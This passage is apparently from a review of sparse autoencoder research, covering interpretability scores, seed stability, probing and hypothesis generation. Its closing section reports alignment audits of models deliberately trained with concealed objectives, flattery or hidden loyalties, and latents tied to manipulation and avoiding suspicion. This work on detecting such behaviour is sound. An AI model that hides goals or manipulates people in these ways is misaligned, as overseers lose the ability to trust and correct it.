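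In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to rate interpretability. Latents scored higher than neurons or the directions found by standard methods such as principal component analysis. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

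These studies are still good evidence that some latents are remarkably coherent. But Templeton and colleagues highlighted striking latents, so their examples are weak evidence about typical ones. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and looking at whichever latents fire. In their experience, these latents do not seem to match a crisp explanation perfectly.

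### Latents against neurons on labelled text

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared latents with neurons on five labelled datasets, covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. They treated each coordinate of the activation as a neuron. For each concept, they listed the 80 Gemma-2-2B neurons and the 80 Gemma Scope latents with the highest average activity. On parts of speech, the lists for the four classes overlapped by about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with 16,384 latents, and by even less for one with 65,536 latents.

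Overlap is a crude measure, because a unit that fires weakly on nouns and strongly on verbs still distinguishes them. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of a unit's activity on each concept. If $f_i$ is the distribution of activity on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits, their separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

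The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Across the five datasets, the average score ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for neurons, 0.43 to 0.65 for the smaller SAE, and 0.45 to 0.71 for the larger one.

Sparsity alone could produce part of this gain. A unit scores 1 whenever all its activity falls on one concept, so a latent that fires on a single text gets a perfect score whatever it represents. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more such rare latents. Comparing against an SAE with random weights would show how much sparsity contributes, but the comparison here uses neurons instead. The score also needs labelled concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tries to remove this requirement with a label-free alternative.

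Fereidouni and colleagues' second test is more convincing because it measures the model's behaviour. They tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving the others intact. For each activity value, their method estimates the probability $p$ that it came from the target concept and multiplies the value by $1 - p$. A good edit lowers accuracy on the target much more than on other concepts. For news topics, accuracy fell by 0.35 more on the target than on other concepts when they edited neurons, and by 0.60 more when they edited the larger SAE. Editing the SAE also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

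Latents outperformed neurons in 38 of 40 such comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers switched off the most active units instead. The advantage therefore depends on a method that uses labelled examples to decide how much to suppress each value.

### How the automated score works

An SAE has far too many latents for people to label, so most recent evidence comes from automated interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure:

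1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out any that fire less than once in a million tokens.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 texts on which it fires most strongly, and ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Assemble 50 texts on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random texts on which it does not fire.
4. Give the description and the 100 texts to a separate GPT-4o-mini, which predicts whether the latent fires on each text. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gets 0.5.

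This version is called *detection*. In *fuzzing*, the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activated the latent. In the older *simulation* method, which takes more compute, the model predicts the latent's activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

A high detection score can make a latent's description seem more exact than it is. Suppose the scoring model correctly classifies 90% of the texts on which the latent fires and 90% of those on which it doesn't, and the latent fires on 1% of ordinary texts. Out of 10,000 ordinary texts, the model will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so the latent fires on only one in twelve of the texts that seem to fit its description.

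The description is also based on the strongest activations, which are often cleaner than the rest, as with the Arabic latent. Testing on weaker activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did, shows some of this difference but does not correct the description.

Low sensitivity, where a latent misses many instances of its concept, barely lowers the score. If 1% of texts are about chess and a latent fires on only half of them, the missed texts make up 0.5% of the total. A sample of 50 texts without activation then contains a missed text about a quarter of the time, so missing half the concept lowers the score by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. Absorption can go undetected in the same way.

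The score doesn't measure abstraction either. A latent that fires on the percent sign is easy to describe and predict, but the model needs little computation to recognise that sign.

Smith and colleagues point out that averaging the score over randomly chosen latents can also be misleading, because it ignores how often each latent fires. As an invented example, suppose an SAE has 100 latents that each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.5, and 9,900 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand and score 0.9. The average score is 0.896. But about 50 of the 60 latents active on a typical token are low-scoring ones that nobody can describe, and weighting by how often latents fire lowers the average to 0.57. Smith and colleagues explored this kind of weighting in their own tests.

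### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common SAE scores depend on what the SAE learns. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while restricting some weights to random values, in three ways:

- With a fully frozen decoder, every decoder vector stays at its random starting direction, but the encoder can learn.
- With a softly frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
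- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that latents test for stay random, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with 160 active latents per token. The second column gives the largest share of a decoder vector's squared length that can point away from its starting direction. In the probing test, a classifier detects a labelled concept from the single most useful latent, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test is RAVEL, described below.

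| SAE | Decoder free to learn | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen, limit 0.8 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Softly frozen, limit 0.9 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Softly frozen, limit 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fully frozen, uniform directions | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Fully frozen, matched directions | 0% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
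| Frozen encoder | 100% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Matched" directions are random vectors drawn to have the same overall covariance as real activations, so they contain some information about the model.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAEs match fully trained ones on standard tests. Their headline comparison gives the frozen SAEs 0.79 for explained variance, 0.87 for the automated score, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing. However, no single frozen SAE did that well on all four. The probing figure comes from the fully frozen decoder, and the other three come from the softly frozen one.

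The softly frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 fixes 64% (0.8²) of a unit vector's squared length and leaves up to 36% to be learned, so the learned part can have a length of 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a softly frozen vector can move from almost no alignment with a feature to a similarity of about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of these vectors is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match but still allows a partial match far better than chance.

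The stricter limits suggest that the learned part matters a great deal. Freeing 10% of the squared length closes more than half of the gap between fully frozen uniform directions and full training, in both reconstruction and editing. The softly frozen SAE's near-equal scores therefore do not show that random directions are enough. They are still a problem for anyone who wants to treat each decoder vector as a feature of the model, because the SAE can score well with vectors that point mostly in arbitrary directions.

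The softly frozen SAE had an average automated score of about 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. But this score depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and the softly frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Training therefore makes firing patterns much easier to describe. Those 30% may score well because real activations form clusters, so even a random direction sometimes picks out similar texts.

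Probing with one latent barely distinguishes trained directions from random ones at layer 12. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. The gap was wider when the classifier could use five latents (0.85 for trained directions, 0.80 for the fully frozen decoder with matched directions). It was also wider at layer 19, where the single-latent scores were 0.81 and 0.73.

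RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. Given "Paris is in France", the researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The researchers train on examples to select which latents to replace, so RAVEL evaluates selected groups of latents instead of individual ones. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

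An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5, with 0 for the change and nearly 1 for preservation. The fully frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real effect. At layer 19, and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. We can learn little from those cases because even the fully trained SAEs hardly worked.

Across the layers and models tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Makelov and colleagues had also found a large gap between trained and random decoders on their name-prediction task. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their data support that narrower conclusion, especially for single-latent probing.

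### SAEs on language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs normally but randomised the language models, which were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also tested the models before any training, and ran a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

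The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively poorly when the model was small, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

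High scores on a random model are less strange than they sound. A random network still processes the same token in a consistent way. If its input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is the sparse code, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Randomizing the weights changes the directions but not the sparse code, so an SAE could still find a latent for each common token. Heap and colleagues' small experiments suggest that random layers with a ReLU may even make the data sparser, but they do not establish which effect explains the results in full-size models.

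If this explanation is right, latents from random models should mostly respond to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues checked by measuring the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v,$$

where $\pi_v$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $v$. It is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. So the trained models' latents did become less tied to specific tokens, but the automated score failed to register it.

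An early version of Heap and colleagues' paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title is narrower, and they say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. They cite an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure after training. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily sparse in the input, so a random network may have less existing structure to pass on from its input.

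In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and checked which latents reappeared. Many did for a trained GPT-2 but very few for a randomly initialised one, so this measure also separates the two cases, even though latents from the random model could still get high automated scores.

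### Do the same latents come back?

If an SAE latent represents something a trained model uses, a second SAE training run should probably find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

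Separate training runs shared 42% of 32,768 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any other run. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced agreement between runs, while longer training increased it.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones had excellent descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A good description therefore does not guarantee that a second run would find the same latent, and any single run misses some latents that people could understand.

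Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more finely with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7, which averaged about 75%. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to match. The models and dictionary sizes also differed.

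The SAE design affected stability too. With an L1 penalty, as many as 81% of latents were stable, but reconstruction was worse. At an explained variance of 0.90, 60% of JumpReLU latents were stable, compared with 50% of TopK latents. More training helped up to a point, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often. Even so, removing the stable ones damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often tracked phrases and grammatical roles. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

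Unstable latents may not be noise. As a group, they occupied much the same part of the activation space from one run to another, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents corresponding to those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a crowded plane. This shows one way instability can arise, but it may not explain every unstable latent.

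Combining runs can produce a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and it was competitive on the SAEBench tests. The method requires training several SAEs first.

Another check is to vary the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows how many latents in Gemma-2-2B matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

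| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, and automated scores did not rise consistently with more data. In one ReLU SAE, the automated score was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. When Ghosh and colleagues selected unusual activations for training, automated scores rose in 79% of comparisons, while reconstruction generally got worse. Someone who chooses an SAE by its automated score could therefore easily pick one whose latents are far from stable.

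A looser measure in the same study looks more reassuring. It counts latents for which the encoder and decoder comparisons pick the same partner, even if the partners are not similar. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK latents met this criterion. In one such pair from the ReLU SAEs, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Some example pairs also had the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. The measure may therefore partly reflect similarities that the SAEs had before training.

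### Does a latent survive a change of wording?

A latent that recurs in every run could still be an unreliable detector. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that latents active at least half the time nearly always stayed active after paraphrasing, while those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time often did not.

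As the number of active latents, $k$, rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.65 to 0.50, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size had almost no effect. Following the advice to raise L0 to avoid mixed features may therefore also make rare latents less dependable.

The cause seems to be the cutoff in TopK. With a larger $k$, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push one latent out and let another in. After paraphrasing, 94% of the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the original latents ranked above their closest competitors after paraphrasing. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about 9 percentage points with little change in reconstruction.

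Some of these failures are legitimate, because a latent that tracks a particular word should switch off when that word disappears. Huang and colleagues also left out latents that fired less than 0.5% of the time, since there were too few examples to measure them well. Many latents in ordinary SAEs fire that rarely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, even the stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average.

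### What "interpretable" has been shown to mean

SAE latents are interpretable, in the best-supported sense, because people or language models can often describe when they fire. This works better for latents than for neurons, and much better for trained encoders than for random ones. But latents from SAEs fitted to untrained language models can be described equally well, so a description alone is not evidence of anything the model learned.

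Other measurements do provide evidence that SAEs find structure specific to trained models. After training, latents depend less on individual tokens and recur much more often across runs, and learned decoder vectors support edits that fully random ones do not. These results concern whole dictionaries, so they don't establish that any particular latent matches a unit of the model's own computation.

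The share of latents that recur reliably ranges from under a third to about four-fifths, depending on the model, the SAE design and the criterion. The most useful additional check on a claim about one latent is therefore whether it recurs in a second SAE trained with a different random seed. Paraphrases can then show whether the latent responds to a meaning or only to particular wording.

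## How useful are the features for detecting known concepts and discovering new ones?

A company that wants to flag angry emails can label a few hundred examples and train a linear probe on them, so an SAE has to improve on that probe. If the company instead wants to find out why customers leave, it has no concept to label yet, and the usual alternatives to an SAE are word counts, topic models or asking a language model to read the emails and suggest reasons.

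### Detecting a named concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how well SAEs help detect known concepts on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each text, they encoded Gemma-2-9B's last-token activation with Gemma Scope SAEs. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the full activation and with four other standard classifiers. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

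Anyone who tries enough SAE probes will find one that beats the baseline on a particular test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method in a toolkit, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation examples, and applies it to new data. They compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers with the same toolkit plus SAE probes. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

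An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Using a few meaningful latents might still reduce overfitting when training data are scarce or flawed. The researchers tested this in four such conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits | No gain |
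| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkits | No gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or altered, 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse |

The last two rows compare single probes because the validation examples in those rows do not resemble the test examples, so a practitioner could not use the validation examples to choose a method.

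Latents can fail under distribution shift. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not include this limitation. Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions helped on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The losses therefore came more from relevant latents that stopped working than from the probe's reliance on irrelevant ones.

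The result also depends on how hard researchers work on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe access to all tokens too. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the improved probe computes

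$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}},$$

where training sets both $q$, which decides how much weight each token gets, and $v$, which detects the concept. With this baseline in the toolkit, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Newer SAE designs did not change the picture much. Across eight designs released over two years, probing accuracy rose slightly, but by less than the scatter in the data.

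### Harmful intent in altered prompts

In a parallel study at Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues looked at one concept in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, regardless of whether the model would comply. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from a different distribution. This last group came from other datasets and included new kinds of rewording, some of which disguised harmful requests while others put harmful-looking text to an innocent use.

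A linear probe on the full activation had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the shifted data. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with fewer inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

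The original SAEs were trained on little real conversation, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well.

Several explanations could account for the rest of the gap:

- *The SAE lost information.* A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction, which draws on every active latent, had an AUC only 0.002 lower on validation data but 0.048 lower on shifted data. That means it misranked about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Fine-tuning reduced the loss to 0.039.
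- *A relevant latent was missing.* The benefit of chat data suggests that this was part of the problem. But adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so too few relevant examples probably don't explain what remained.
- *Harmful intent is not one feature.* The model may combine many concepts, such as danger and violence, in proportions that a dense probe can match but 20 latents cannot. If the concept were merely vague, however, it would be odd for a linear probe to generalise so well.
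- *Accidental patterns have latents too.* A sparse probe has no particular reason to prefer the latent for violence over a latent for some quirk of formatting.

Only the loss of information has been measured directly, and that measurement shows that sparsity in the probe was not the only cause. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, which seems right since SAEs show many of these faults elsewhere.

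Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise, because relying on fewer concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier better. Neel Nanda, who took part in the study, replied that a complete and crisp dictionary should have done better than this, and that he would have been satisfied if the SAE had come close. Marks's objection makes the result weaker evidence about the quality of the dictionary, but for someone who needs a detector for harmful requests, the linear probe still works better and takes less compute.

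The DeepMind team deprioritized fundamental SAE research partly because of this study. Smith and colleagues also cited negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, known flaws such as absorption, and the shortage of tasks on which SAEs beat good baselines. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

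### Why discovery may be easier

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these negative results all come from tasks where the researcher starts with a known concept and uses the SAE to detect it or steer a model with it. These results include the steering benchmark AxBench, where logistic regression and prompting also beat SAEs at detection. SAEs have done well on tasks where the researcher is looking for an unknown concept. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline attract readers, and learn that mentions of surprise do.

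A latent can be useful for discovery even if it is too unreliable to use as a detector. For example, a latent for questions might fire on only half of the headlines that contain one, so it would miss the other half as a detector. But someone who reads its description can still test whether questions affect clicks, by having a person or a language model label every headline for questions instead of relying on the latent. An inaccurate description also does limited harm, because it fails the same test.

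This protects against false leads but not against missed concepts. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, or has merged it with something else, the concept never reaches the list, and later tests won't reveal that it is missing. Researchers therefore have to judge a discovery tool by what it finds that other methods miss.

The division between known and unknown concepts also seems slightly misplaced, because the absence of labels may matter more than whether the user can name the concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested searches for texts with a named property, such as hedging or a particular tone. They ranked texts by the activity of latents whose descriptions matched the query. This matched or beat ordinary text embeddings, particularly on chat data like the SAE's own training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive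 loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text *about* loops, while the SAE returned a text that was repeating itself. The user knew the concept but had no labelled examples. Marks makes a related point about removing a known bias from a classifier when no data isolate it, although deleting gendered words later worked well on the task he had used.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The best-tested method of discovery is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Several of them also wrote the position paper. The method starts from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates, and has three steps:

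1. Train a small SAE on embeddings of the texts, without using the outcome.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only 20 of them.
3. Have a language model describe each remaining latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis.

Step 2 selects latents, but the user wants descriptions that predict the outcome. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent fires and $\hat Z$ be 1 when a text fits the description. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, the *separation* of the description is

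$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 0]\,\big|,$$

and $S(Z)$ is the same quantity for the latent. Movva and colleagues prove that the two differ by at most

$$\frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0])},$$

where precision and recall measure the agreement between description and latent. If both are 0.9 and the concept occurs in 5% of texts, the bound is 0.105. A latent with a separation of 0.16 then has a description with a separation of at least 0.055. At a precision and recall of 0.8, the bound rises to 0.21 and guarantees nothing. Since most of the effects they found in headlines were between 0.08 and 0.16, descriptions would have to be very accurate for the theorem alone to be enough.

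Movva and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions on new texts. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text for all 20 concepts, and the researchers counted how many concepts remained statistically significant in a single regression on all 20. The outcomes were which of two headlines for a story got more clicks, the star rating of a restaurant review, and the party of a speaker in the US Congress.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for speeches |
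|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name the network's units, while HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples. HypotheSAEs also predicted the outcome best on headlines and speeches. HypoGeniC was slightly ahead on reviews, partly because some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal, nearly restate the rating.

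HypotheSAEs also added to earlier research on the same data. A regression on 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speeches had an AUC of 0.61. With 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, the AUC was 0.74, and 28 of the hypotheses remained significant when the phrases were included. One of these was criticism of oil companies, which is more informative than the phrase "oil companies" alone.

These are good results against real alternatives, and the final test does not depend on the SAE. But the comparison partly reflects cost, since NLParam and HypoGeniC used 20,000 speeches because labelling more would have been expensive, whereas HypotheSAEs used 114,000. All the methods relied on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and newer language models might suggest better hypotheses from the same examples. A significant association also doesn't show that adding surprise to a headline would bring more clicks,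 since surprising headlines may differ in other ways.

Later work has extended the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers choose variables to control for when selecting latents. For example, Republicans might use a phrase more often only because they spoke more about one subject. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many hypotheses and formally tests all of them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for signs of AI-written text and reports that the signs it finds make strong classifiers.

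### Finding faults in datasets

SAE latents can reveal accidental patterns in a dataset that nobody thought to look for. While preparing their study of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues listed the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any probe. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

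Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where a latent that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. AI texts tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. But an ordinary logistic regression probe revealed the same pattern, responding most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE was more convenient, because public tools already displayed its latents, and it could separate several patterns that a single probe would blend together.

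Another latent seemed to detect labelling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of CoLA's labels, and on those sentences the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels.

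That comparison favours the latent more than it seems to. On the disputed sentences, the original labels are wrong by definition, so a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would score 0%, and a coin toss would score 50%. Across all sentences, the latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences once the researchers looked for them.

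Jiang and colleagues found a pattern that their language-model baseline missed. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of its SAE's 65,536 latents fired in each text, and looked for pairs of latents that tended to occur together. Their measure was

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ fires and $p(i,j)$ the share in which both do. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together, however rare they are. That makes it sensitive to small groups of odd texts. When the researchers hid ten of these, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the SAE method recovered the odd combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them on some shufflings of the data and missed them on others.

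They then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a latent for hope in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ended many solutions to mathematics problems. They tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even on programming questions, particularly those with several parts and a named character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the comparison model, never used it. This is one of the stronger cases for SAEs, because the researchers started without a hypothesis and then tested the result on the model itself.

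Similar methods can compare models through their outputs. Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time. The differences they found with an SAE were larger on average than those a language model proposed, and cost between an eighth and a half as much to find. The SAE used the activations of a separate model that only read the texts, so these results are not evidence about Grok-4's own activations.

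### Audits inside the laboratories

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In 2025, Anthropic asked several teams to audit a model it had trained to have a concealed objective. The three teams with access to the model and its training data all found the objective, some with the help of SAE latents that fired on incriminating documents. But Marks, who helped run the exercise, later noted that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning and needs no SAE, also worked well. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success when AI agents attempted the same task.

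Because one exercise is a small sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours such as flattery or hidden loyalties. An AI investigator tries to uncover each behaviour with different sets of tools, including SAEs. Tools that worked well on their own did not always help the investigator, which suggests that a list of interpretable latents is of little use if the investigator cannot tell which ones matter.

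Anthropic also uses SAEs on its commercial models. It tried SAE latents as a practical tool in its February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, it trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and examined latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These are real uses in safety work, but neither includes a comparison showing what the assessment would have missed without SAEs.

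Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a transcript that already looks worrying, find the important latents in it, then use them to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose. The number of activations to examine makes this difficult. With 100 active latents per token, a 1,000-token response produces 100,000 activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

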